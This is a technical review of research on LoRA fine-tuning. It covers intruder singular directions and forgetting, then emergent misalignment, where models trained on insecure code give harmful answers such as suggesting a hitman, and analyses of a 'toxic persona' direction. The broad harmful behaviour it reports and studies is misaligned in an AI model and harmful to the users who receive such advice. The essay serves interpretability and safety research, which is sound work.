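Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on six classification tasks, including judging sentiment, checking facts and recognising duplicate questions. They used ranks from 1 to 64 and set α to twice the rank. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, every adapter came within one percentage point of full fine-tuning. Adapters of rank 16 or less consistently produced intruders among the top 10 directions. Adapters of rank 64 produced few or none, and full fine-tuning almost never produced any. The counts were nearly the same across five random seeds.

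The larger models were versions of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow general instructions and versions of LLaMA2-7B tuned on mathematics (the MetaMath dataset) or code (Magicoder), all trained by other groups. LLaMA2-7B had intruders at ranks 16, 64 and 256. A mathematics adapter of rank 2048 had none, and its results closely resembled full fine-tuning at every threshold.

Code is a partial exception. The fully fine-tuned code model also had some intruder dimensions when the threshold was high, and it looked much like the LoRA versions across the whole matrix, not just the top 10 singular vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues suspect that code differs so much from most pretraining text that even full fine-tuning has to make large changes.

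A higher rank helps prevent intruders only if training spreads the update across the extra directions. When the researchers fixed α at 8 for RoBERTa, as early work on LoRA did, intruders appeared at every rank, though task accuracy was about the same. They also measured the effective rank, an estimate of how many directions an update actually uses. An adapter of rank 768 had an effective rank below 50 with α at 8 and above 100 with α at twice the rank, while full fine-tuning exceeded 400.

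Intruders build up gradually. In a matrix that Shuttleworth and colleagues followed through training, the intruder moved up the ranking as its singular value grew, and its direction kept changing. Rank-8 adapters acquired more intruders when trained on more data, whereas the number in rank-1 adapters levelled off. Higher learning rates also led to more intruders, even among models that ended with similar accuracy. Intruders also accumulate when a model learns several tasks in sequence with LoRA.

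Shuttleworth and colleagues also found intruder dimensions in all four LoRA variants they tested on RoBERTa. AdaLoRA divides a budget of rank among the matrices, and LoRA+ trains A and B at different learning rates. PiSSA, which produced many intruders, starts the adapter from the pretrained matrix's strongest singular vectors. VeRA freezes two random matrices and trains only numbers that rescale their outputs. At rank 64, the variants usually had very few intruders, like standard LoRA.

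Later work also found intruders in more recent models. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) derive from a pretrained matrix how strong an update must be to create an intruder, and they tested their predictions on several model families. With rank-256 adapters and the same training recipe, the share of matrices with an intruder ranged from 0% in OLMo-2-7B to 91% in Mistral-7B. The share was 8% to 17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at most 0.5% after full fine-tuning. In Mamba-2.8b, which has no attention heads, it was 45%.

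The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning thus holds up, but how many intruders a LoRA model has depends heavily on the pretrained model. The number of intruders also seems to matter in practice. The Mistral adapter lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from 62.6% to 53.4%, while OLMo-2 lost no accuracy.

### The link with forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on text like that used in pretraining. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the words that occur in the text. It is easy to compute for LLaMA2-7B, which predicts the next token. RoBERTa was trained to fill in hidden words, so the researchers computed a "pseudo-loss" by hiding words in text from four of its pretraining datasets and scoring the model's guesses.

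The Spearman correlation between the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting was 0.971 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for LLaMA2-7B, where 1 would mean that both quantities rank the models in the same order. The correlation between the number of intruders and accuracy on the new task was −0.34 for RoBERTa and −0.32 for LLaMA2-7B, and neither differed significantly from zero. Models with more intruders tended to have forgotten more, with no sign that they had learned the new task better.

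The RoBERTa correlation of 0.971 is less convincing than it looks. All the measurements come from rank-8 adapters trained on a single task, differing only in learning rate and training time, and the p-values imply that there were only 15 measurements. A higher learning rate or longer training makes the whole update larger, which would produce more intruders and more forgetting even if the intruders were harmless. The LLaMA2-7B correlation is based on about 30 measurements from more varied models, and it is much weaker.

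### Shrinking the intruders

To find out whether the intruders cause the forgetting, the researchers changed their strength in finished models. In every matrix that had an intruder, they took the top one, with output direction u, input direction v and singular value σ, and computed

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ,

where ΔW is the update. At λ = 1 nothing changes, at λ = 0.3 the intruder keeps 30% of its strength, and at λ = 0 it disappears. All other singular vectors and values of the fine-tuned matrix stay as they were.

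The table gives the results for LLaMA2-7B. For example, if fine-tuning had raised the pretraining loss from 2.0 to 2.3, a change of −33.3% in forgetting would lower it to 2.2.

| Training data | Rank | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 | Task accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Task accuracy, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | −46.5% | −15.0% | −28.2% | −2.7% |
| Mathematics | 64 | −29.1% | −5.8% | −14.2% | +0.3% |
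| Mathematics | 256 | −33.3% | −0.1% | −15.5% | +0.5% |
| Code | 16 | −37.5% | −1.6% | −13.2% | −0.1% |
| Code | 64 | −12.7% | −5.0% | −4.3% | +0.3% |
| Code | 256 | −12.8% | −4.3% | −7.0% | −0.9% |

The most favourable result came from the rank-256 mathematics adapter, where shrinking the intruders to 30% cut forgetting by a third and reduced task accuracy by 0.1%. Doing the same to the rank-16 mathematics adapter reduced its accuracy by 15%, so a good part of its performance on the new task depended on those intruders. A milder reduction, to 70%, lowered forgetting in all six models. The loss of task accuracy was small in almost all of them and never exceeded 2.7%.

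RoBERTa followed the same pattern. For a rank-8 adapter trained to recognise duplicate questions, shrinking the intruders to 70% of their original strength cut forgetting by 33.2% with no loss of accuracy. At rank 1, the intruder makes up nearly all of the adapter's contribution to a matrix, and shrinking it to 10% (λ = 0.1) lowered the sentence-entailment model's accuracy by 18.7% and its forgetting by only 13.3%. Strengthening the intruders by half left accuracy about the same but made forgetting considerably worse.

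To check whether RoBERTa tolerates the shrinking of any strong direction, Shuttleworth and colleagues also rescaled a pretrained singular vector next to the intruder in the ranking. Shrinking the pretrained vector increased forgetting sharply and hurt performance on the new task more than shrinking the intruder did. This happened on all three tasks they tested, at both rank 1 and rank 8.

So the intruders do contribute to forgetting, and much of their strength is unnecessary for the new task. This is plausible because the training data reward progress on the new task but don't penalise a direction for growing larger than necessary and disturbing predictions on unrelated text. The size of the contrast may partly reflect the measurements, though. Accuracy only records whether the right answer ranks first, so it can stay constant while the model becomes less sure of that answer, whereas pretraining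 loss registers even small shifts in the probabilities.

If shrinking one intruder direction improves the model's predictions on ordinary text, the remaining weights must still have been able to support better predictions, and the intruder was disrupting that computation without erasing it. This is compatible with much of the preservation view, since the old mechanisms can be largely present and still work badly while the adapter is on.

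The recovery was only partial, even when setting λ to 0 completely removed the top intruder in each matrix. This is partly because some matrices have several intruders, of which the procedure removes only one, and the adapter also changes matrices that have none. The intruders are also not exactly at right angles to the old singular vectors, so the other singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix differ slightly from the originals. Removing the top intruders therefore doesn't restore the pretrained model.

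### Is it the newness or the size?

The name "intruder" suggests that a direction does harm because it is foreign to the pretrained matrix. Its size may matter more. Wang, Gu and Huang (2025), in *VeFA*, analyse a single linear layer whose pretrained weights are already the best possible for the pretraining data. They show that an update Δ raises the expected squared error on those data by

Tr(ΔΣΔᵀ),

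where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over pretraining inputs x. The expression equals the average squared length of Δx, the change that the update makes to the layer's output.

Multiplying the update by λ multiplies this harm by λ². Shrinking an update to 70% would remove 51% of its harm, and shrinking it to 30% would remove 91%, so the milder reduction should remove about 56% as much harm as the stronger one. In the table, the three mathematics adapters are fairly close to this, at 47% to 61%. One of the code adapters is also close, at 55%, but the other two are at about 35%. A real network has many layers and a different loss, so we should expect a rough fit at best.

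The formula also counts against the idea that directions do harm because they are new. Rotating the outputs of Δ leaves the expression unchanged, so two updates with the same strengths and input directions do equal damage, whether their output directions are old or new. The damage depends on how strongly pretraining text activates the update's input directions, but the search for intruders covers only output directions. In a full network, the output direction can matter because later layers use the output, but the single-layer analysis gives no reason to expect a new direction to be worse than an old one.

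Wang and colleagues think the part of an update that lies outside the main output space of the pretrained matrix plays a special role. When they removed this part from LoRA models that had become worse at other tasks, performance often partly recovered. But removing it also makes the update smaller, so the recovery doesn't show whether the harm came from the update's direction or its size.

*Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (Wi and Park, 2026) also links forgetting to the size of the update, specifically to uncontrolled growth in the adapter's singular values. Wi and Park report that their method, which limits this growth, retains more pretrained knowledge and improves performance on the new tasks.

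Xie and Alanwar used their formula to lower α layer by layer in the Mistral model, which cut forgetting by 62% with no loss of accuracy on mathematics problems. However, lowering α by the same amount in every layer worked about equally well, and so did retraining at half the learning rate. Evidently, one can avoid most of this forgetting without identifying any intruders. The location of an update still matters to some degree, because strengthening it only in layers where intruders were expected to appear did more damage than an equally large change in the other layers.

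An experiment could separate the effects better by comparing shrinking the intruder with removing an equal amount of strength from the rest of the same update. Shuttleworth and colleagues used neighbouring pretrained vectors as a control, which is useful for a different purpose. Pretraining had tuned those vectors to ordinary text, so the harm from weakening them is unsurprising.

### What an intruder count can miss

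Wang and colleagues object to cosine similarity as a measure of forgetting because it depends on the order of a network's hidden units. In their two-unit example, a harmless swap of the units lowers the best match between old and new singular vectors to 0.74. They propose comparing spaces of directions instead, and calling a vector an intruder if little of it lies in the space spanned by the pretrained matrix's main output directions.

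The new definition has the advantage that a mix of five strong old directions no longer counts as new, but it still depends on how the units are ordered. If a matrix is diag(5, 0.01), its main output direction is the first axis, and swapping the two units makes it the second axis. This objection has limited force here because fine-tuning has no particular reason to reorder units. The scaling experiments also measure the model's behavior, which doesn't depend on the ordering.

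A more serious problem is that harmful changes can leave no intruders, so a count of zero does not guarantee that the old mechanisms still work. Xie and Alanwar constructed an artificial update concentrated along directions the pretrained matrix had used only weakly. This produced a strong new singular value, but the procedure never counted an intruder because the direction already existed. Hu and colleagues thought that LoRA mostly amplifies features of this kind. The update that silenced a channel by turning diag(5, 3) into diag(0, 3) also creates no new direction.

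None of these experiments identifies a mechanism that an intruder disturbs, which is the largest gap in the case for interference. Pretraining loss is an average over many kinds of text, so it could rise because the model has become slightly worse at everything or because one ability has broken down. It also doesn't show whether an intruder overrides the output of an attention head, changes what a later head receives, or just adds noise to the residual stream. One could investigate this by taking a model with strong intruders and testing a circuit with known parts, such as the heads that track objects in boxes, before and after shrinking the intruders.

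## The case that LoRA recruits representations the model already had

Training a model on one narrow task sometimes changes its answers to unrelated questions. On the recruitment view, this happens because training strengthens a representation the model already had, which influences many kinds of answers. The main evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which harmful behavior spreads beyond the training task.

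### Insecure code and its side effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy. No comment mentions the flaw. Such data are covert because the text doesn't show the harm, whereas bad medical advice is overt.

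After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who said they had had enough of their husband.

The main test has eight open-ended questions, none of them about code. Some ask about the model's own views or wishes, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what it thinks about gender roles. Others come from a user who is bored, wants to make money quickly or has had enough of their husband. A separate GPT-4o model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values and, separately, on coherence. According to the supplement, Betley and colleagues exclude answers that score below 50 on coherence and count the rest as misaligned if they score below 30 on alignment.

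By this rule, 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% before training. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. However, Betley and colleagues had selected the eight questions. On their pre-registered set of 48, the GPT-4o rate was only 6%, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

The effect is also much weaker in the open models whose internals outside researchers can study. Betley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba, with rank-32 LoRA and reported a rate of 4.7%. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) repeated this training in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* and got 6.6%. Much of the evidence about mechanisms therefore concerns differences of a few percentage points.

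Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code and others on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Neither produced similar misalignment. The second control is more informative because the code is the same and only its apparent purpose differs. They concluded that the misalignment depends on the perceived intent behind the answers.

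Pretraining alone can apparently supply whatever fine-tuning on insecure code draws on to produce misaligned answers, so later safety training doesn't seem to be necessary. After this fine-tuning, the pretrained-only base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B answered every question with code. Betley and colleagues therefore embedded the questions in the code of a small web application and accepted only answers with a coherence score of at least 95. The base model then gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while base models fine-tuned on secure code did not.

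### A character in the pretraining data

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a candidate in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for a sample of its pretraining text. They then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, and added the 1,000 most promising to the original model's activations one at a time.

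The "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The autoencoder had learned this feature from pretraining text, so fine-tuning had probably strengthened a feature the model already had.

Two other results from the same work fit this account. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, though a reward is a single number and contains very little information about how to be harmful in general. 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Both results would be surprising if the model had to learn or unlearn a new way of behaving.

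*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Misalignment training amplified features related to deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas (characters that users ask a model to play to get around its restrictions), and weakened features related to the assistant's identity. Adding a single feature to an aligned model raised its misalignment rate to as much as 62%.

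Drake and Eberstadt apply the persona account to LoRA. They argue that training rewards any change that makes the insecure answers more likely. Learning a dedicated skill of writing flawed code would take many adjustments, and a small adapter can make only a few. But the model already represents a kind of speaker who gives harmful answers and is somewhat more likely to write insecure code. Strengthening that representation lowers the loss with few adjustments. It also influences answers about husbands and ruling the world, so the harm spreads beyond code.

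On this view, as on the preservation view, the adapter needs to contain very little, which would explain how 207 numbers could tune RoBERTa. Unlike the preservation view, this one implies that the surviving representation now operates in places where it previously had little influence.

### How to compute a persona direction

To test the argument, Drake and Eberstadt needed to locate the persona inside the model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose model, in its base and instruction-tuned versions. They collected answers to the eight questions, had another language model judge them, and recorded the residual-stream activations for misaligned and aligned answers. The persona direction is the difference between the two averages:

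P = (mean activation on misaligned answers) − (mean activation on aligned answers).

If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for misaligned answers and (1, 1) for aligned ones, P would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. The real vectors have 5,120 numbers, and the researchers scaled P to length 1.

They also measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model overall by subtracting the original model's average activations on a fixed set of texts from the fine-tuned model's. The cosine similarity between this shift and P measures how much of the shift was towards the persona.

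A rival explanation is that fine-tuning wears away safety training and returns the model to an earlier, less polite state. One check used a second direction, from the base model to the instruction-tuned one. Fine-tuning moved every instruction-tuned model back along this direction, with cosines of about −0.75 to −0.80, whether the training code was secure or insecure. Only LoRA models trained on insecure code moved towards the persona, with a cosine of 0.11 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.15 for the base model. The cosine was about zero for LoRA models trained on secure code.

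The secure-code models lost as much of their safety training and stayed harmless, so that loss can't be the whole explanation. But the movement towards the persona is a small part of the shift that training produced. A cosine of 0.11 accounts for just over 1% of the shift's squared length, while a cosine of −0.75 accounts for 56%. The small component could still be the one that matters for behaviour, but only intervention can establish whether it is.

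### Was the persona there before?

LoRA can only recruit a representation that existed before fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the base model's activations already separate misaligned from aligned answers. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen misaligned answer scores higher than a randomly chosen aligned one, was about 0.89. A control with shuffled labels gave 0.5, the same as guessing. The result held for directions from four separate LoRA runs, with AUCs from 0.84 to 0.93.

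Recruitment requires this, but the requirement is easy to satisfy. Any good language model can presumably distinguish advice to hire a hitman from advice to see a counsellor. A direction that separates the two might represent harmful content without representing a character who would produce it.

Nadaf's method deals with this problem. He took Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any misalignment training and ran it on the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker. For each of four subjects (code, medicine, finance and sports), he extracted the four main directions of this difference.

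The spaces spanned by these directions for the four subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, 657 times as much as random spaces of the same size would. Nadaf also built comparison spaces from differences in writing style, and most of the shared persona space lay outside the shared style space. Some of the agreement may come from the method, since the reckless and cautious descriptions were similar for every subject. Still, the model had a representation of reckless speakers that applied across subjects, including code, before any harmful fine-tuning.

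Nadaf's approach also avoids a circularity in Drake and Eberstadt's. They estimated their main persona direction from LoRA models trained on insecure code, then used it to measure how far such models had moved towards the persona. The direction may include quirks of those models, which would make LoRA on insecure code look more persona-like than other kinds of training. Repeating the LoRA runs with new random seeds only partly helps, because the new runs use the same data and method. Drake and Eberstadt did at least estimate the direction without using the secure-code models or the fully fine-tuned ones.

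### Does the adapter write to it?

Drake and Eberstadt next measured how much of each weight update acts along the persona direction, relative to random directions. A score of 1 means no more than chance. The figures combine four training runs per model:

| Model | Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Insecure code | 3.68 | 1.43 |
| Instruction-tuned | Secure code | 1.71 | 1.45 |
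| Base | Insecure code | 3.15 | 1.32 |
| Base | Secure code | 1.37 | 1.28 |

LoRA on insecure code stands out in both versions of the model. It also had a larger effect on behaviour in the instruction-tuned model, which gave misaligned answers in 3.4% of cases after LoRA, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data.

The figure of 3.7 times chance overstates the concentration because random directions are a weak baseline. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so almost any meaningful direction may score above 1. In a separate check on models trained on bad medical advice, the persona direction scored 2.40, but an unrelated sentiment direction scored 2.00. Drake and Eberstadt call this check inconclusive. Secure code is a better baseline for the LoRA result, and the concentration is a little more than double that baseline.

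### Does it lower the training loss?

If the persona is a shortcut, pushing the model towards it should also make the insecure answers more likely even before training. Drake and Eberstadt added small multiples of P to the instruction-tuned model's activations while it read the training examples, and measured how the loss changed. Pushing towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. The slope for a random direction was about zero.

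For secure code, however, the slope was −0.37, so about 70% of the benefit has nothing to do with the flaws in the code. The direction might, for instance, also move the model away from its usual way of answering as an assistant, which would help with any training data made up of bare code. More awkwardly, LoRA models trained on secure code didn't move towards the persona even though the slope favoured it, so a slope of this kind evidently can't predict by itself what training will do.

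Nadaf had the same difficulty with a different measure. He calculated how much the first training step would change the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A step on insecure code raised it slightly more than a step on identical code presented as educational. But relative to its size, a step on harmless chat data raised it more than either. The intended purpose of the code seems to affect the direction of training, but less than other differences between datasets do.

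After full fine-tuning on four datasets, the size of Drake and Eberstadt's slope did rank the datasets correctly by misalignment, from insecure code (0.004) through sports and financial advice to medical advice (0.150). This is suggestive, but they trained each model from a single seed, and a random ranking of four datasets would be correct one time in 24.

### Moving the persona and taking it away

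Interventions provide better evidence. Drake and Eberstadt took the persona direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to the activations of another model that shared only its pretraining, a procedure they call a transplant. Across three seeds, this produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. The misaligned answers covered all eight questions, so the effect was weak but broad.

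The contrast is clearer in larger runs of 2,000 answers each. In the base model, the persona direction produced 71 misaligned answers and a random direction produced 18. In a model trained on secure code, the counts were 67 and 1. A sentiment direction produced no more misaligned answers than the random one, so being meaningful is not enough for a direction to have this effect.

Drake and Eberstadt left out a fourth seed because its model had given only one misaligned answer, too few to estimate a direction. In a later test, injecting the direction did not make either of two instruction-tuned models misaligned. So the persona direction can be enough to cause misalignment, but only in some of the models that receive it.

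To test whether the persona is necessary, they removed P from a model's activations as it answered. They used a model trained on bad medical advice because it had more misalignment to remove. Removing P from a band of layers cut the misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, and the answers stayed about as coherent. Removing a random direction left the rate near 22%. Removing P from every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

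So the persona direction accounts for much of the misalignment in that model. But the model was fully fine-tuned on overt data, whereas the argument about easy shortcuts concerns small adapters and covert data. The ablation supports the persona account of emergent misalignment in general more than it supports the account of LoRA.

In a less prominent but more relevant experiment, Drake and Eberstadt trained a rank-32 adapter on insecure code while removing P from the activations, then tested it with nothing removed. The misalignment rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction instead. The model still learned to write insecure code, doing so in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, compared with 10.4% for the control. An adapter that can't use the persona can apparently still learn much of the narrow task in another way, as the shortcut argument predicts, though the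 result comes from one seed.

Presenting the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise worked even better, reducing misalignment from 4.75% to zero and almost eliminating the movement towards the persona. This is consistent with the control by Betley and colleagues.

Nadaf found larger effects in his version of the removal experiment. Removing his persona space from the activations during fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding it to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Because he had found the space before any harmful training, the circularity objection doesn't apply to these results. However, the removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. A model that learns nothing from harmful data won't become misaligned, so the 0.0% doesn't show that the persona space is specifically what makes the harm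 spread. This problem doesn't affect the injection result, which came from the original model.

Training on insecure code also produced little misalignment in Nadaf's model. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Betley and colleagues found the reverse. Nadaf's experiments are good evidence that a persona exists before fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about whether covert code recruits it.

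Removing a persona direction during training can backfire. Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction P during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice by subtracting a fixed amount of it. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50% in three separate runs, but subtracting a random direction did not raise it. They think training compensated by pushing harder towards the persona. This suggests that training on this data pushes the model towards the persona, at least in the overt case.

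### The same heads in three models

If training recruits existing mechanisms, separate fine-tuning runs should tend to use the same parts of the model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested this in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* by training separate rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from each tuned model into the original and ranked the heads by how far this moved the original towards the tuned model's misalignment direction.

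Three heads appeared in the top five of all three models, out of 368 candidates. If each model's top five were a random draw, even one head in common to all three would be very unlikely. Haseeb and Tahir then gave each model's five heads the outputs they would have had in the original model:

| Training data | Tuned model | Top five heads reset | Random heads reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
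| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but every selected set beat all ten random sets. The heads were also partly interchangeable between models. Replacing the outputs of the three shared heads in one model with those from another preserved 59% to 119% of the heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

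This is the kind of evidence that a claim about mechanisms under LoRA needs, but two features of the design make agreement between the three models more likely. First, Haseeb and Tahir estimated all three misalignment directions from the medical model's answers. Second, all three datasets consist of bad answers to people seeking advice, so the models may share heads because their training data are similar. Including a model trained on insecure code would have made the test harder.

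### Harm near the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that similarity to the training data explains more of emergent misalignment than a persona does. They fine-tuned models from several families on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 questions from real chatbot users. For each question, they measured how far the original model's activations were from the average for the training prompts, using one minus the cosine similarity. A language model rated how harmful the tuned model's answer was.

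Questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The Spearman correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations, compared with −0.07 for the original models, so fine-tuning had created the pattern. Betley and colleagues had similarly found that models fine-tuned on insecure code became more misaligned when the questions asked for answers in the form of code.

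To get the correlation of −0.73, Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20, and reported the layer where the correlation was strongest. Averaging hides the variation between individual questions, which is probably large. For the advice datasets, distance also correlates with how open-ended a question is. "What should I do?" leaves more room for harm than "translate this sentence", and it is also closer to the training prompts. This can't explain the insecure-code results, where they found no such link.

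The format of fine-tuning data affects how much misalignment it produces, even when the content stays the same. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. The code versions produced less misalignment in every comparison, by 52.5% on average. Vetter and colleagues report that fine-tuning on human-written harmful documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did.

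Li and colleagues take all this as evidence against a persona. They argue that if the model had become an evil character, it should be evil everywhere, like a model instructed to be evil. When they instructed four models this way, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 for versions of the same models trained on insecure code.

But the average combines opposite results. The correlation was +0.69 for Google's Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, close to Olmo's −0.65 after insecure-code training. Prompted personas evidently don't behave consistently across models, so they are a poor standard for ruling out a persona.

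More importantly, a prompt's distance from the training data predicts whether it will set off harmful behaviour, whereas the persona account describes what happens inside the model when it does. Both could be true, since training could recruit a persona and also tie it to prompts like those in the training data. The distance result does rule out a simple version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning strengthens the persona by the same amount on every prompt.

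### One persona or several?

The strongest objection is that different harmful datasets may not use the same direction. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that they do, because misalignment directions from different models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Li and colleagues report that this holds only for datasets in a similar format. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04.

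They also tried removing directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing that model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If both models had recruited the same persona in the same direction, either removal should have reduced misalignment.

It is less clear why the rate went up. Two directions with a cosine near zero have almost nothing in common, so removing one should leave the other about as it was. The code direction may have included something that suppressed the medical model's harmful answers, or removing it may have disturbed the model more generally. Li and colleagues did not remove a random direction for comparison, and they report this reversal for only one pair of models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the directions are not interchangeable,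 but weak evidence for any more specific claim.

Drake and Eberstadt's paper appeared a month before Li and colleagues' paper, but it contains material for a reply. Drake and Eberstadt also found that the persona directions from different datasets are mostly distinct. They compared these directions after whitening, and they describe the persona as a space with several partly overlapping directions.

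Activations vary much more along some directions than others. Whitening rescales the space so that they vary equally in all directions, by multiplying each vector by C^(−1/2), where C is their covariance matrix. Suppose activations typically vary by 10 horizontally and by 1 vertically. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but only because both have a large horizontal part. Dividing each part by its typical variation gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.

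Whitening can also reveal similarity. With the same variation as above, the cosine between (1, 1) and (−1, 1) rises from 0 to 0.98 after whitening. A raw cosine near zero between code and medical advice therefore doesn't rule out a shared component.

The two studies rank the pairs quite differently:

| Pair of datasets | Li and colleagues, Olmo, raw cosine | Drake and Eberstadt, Qwen2.5, whitened cosine |
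|---|---|---|
| Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | 0.27 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.03 |

In the whitened comparison, code and medical advice are the closest pair, even though they differ in format. Their similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, depending on which LoRA runs Drake and Eberstadt used to estimate the code direction. Similarity between advice datasets largely disappeared, with the cosine between financial and sports advice falling from 0.57 to 0.04. These results count against both the single direction that Soligo and colleagues proposed and the idea that a common format gives models a common misalignment direction.

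An overlap of 0.27 is still modest, since squaring it gives a shared part of about 7%. Code directions from separate LoRA runs had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another, so the code and medical directions are much less alike than two estimates of the same direction. In Drake and Eberstadt's ablation experiment, removing the code direction from the medical model did not reduce its misalignment. The two papers agree that a direction from code data can't be used to repair a model trained on medical advice.

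The evidence therefore supports a weaker recruitment claim, but not the claim that all emergent misalignment uses one universal direction. Models represent harmful or reckless speakers before fine-tuning, strengthening those representations can cause broad misalignment, and harmful training often strengthens them. The training data affect which representations are strengthened and for which prompts. Li and colleagues are right about this, but they haven't shown that the models acquire something new.

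For LoRA, the case rests mainly on one model family and on the experiment that blocked the persona direction during training. All 12 of Li and colleagues' main models were fully fine-tuned, so their results don't directly contradict it. Their code direction may differ from the one a small adapter uses, and Olmo may differ from Qwen. Testing this would require training models with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, on both kinds of data and from the same starting point, and comparing persona directions found before training.

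## When a low-rank update creates a new direction

LoRA often produces intruder dimensions, which are strong singular vectors that don't match any in the pretrained matrix. Full fine-tuning rarely produces them. The cause could be the low rank of the update, which is the obvious explanation, or the large strength that a low-rank update tends to put into a single direction.

The RoBERTa experiments, in which rank-64 adapters had few or no intruders, don't separate the two explanations. Shuttleworth and colleagues set α to twice the rank and kept the product of α and the learning rate constant, so the learning rate was 0.0012 at rank 1 and about 0.00002 at rank 64. The rank-64 adapters may have had few intruders partly because they trained in much smaller steps.

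Xie and Alanwar used the same learning rate at every rank and found the opposite trend. In Mistral-7B, the share of matrices with an intruder rose from 49% at rank 8 to 91% at rank 256. When they kept the rank at 256 and changed only the learning rate, the share covered the whole range:

| Learning rate | 0.000025 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices with an intruder | 0% | 3% | 27% | 91% | 93% | 100% |

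Shuttleworth and colleagues also changed how evenly the adapter's strength was divided, by freezing A with all its singular values at 1 and training only B. The number of intruders fell sharply, although the rank was the same. Multiplying two trained matrices can exaggerate differences between their singular values. If A and B each have singular values of 3 and 1 along matching directions, their product has singular values of 9 and 1.

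### A random matrix with one added direction

A random matrix is the simplest setting for studying how strong a direction must be to stand out. If the entries of a large n × n matrix are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n, its singular values fill the range from 0 to 2. We then add tuvᵀ, a rank-one matrix of strength t, where u and v are random unit vectors.

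The new direction stands out when t is greater than 1. One singular value then separates from the others and ends up at t + 1/t, whereas the largest singular value stays at 2 if t is 1 or less. This threshold follows from a general result that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) proved in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*. To give an intuition for why intruders appear, Shuttleworth and colleagues used the condition that t exceeds 2, the strength of the strongest existing channel, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

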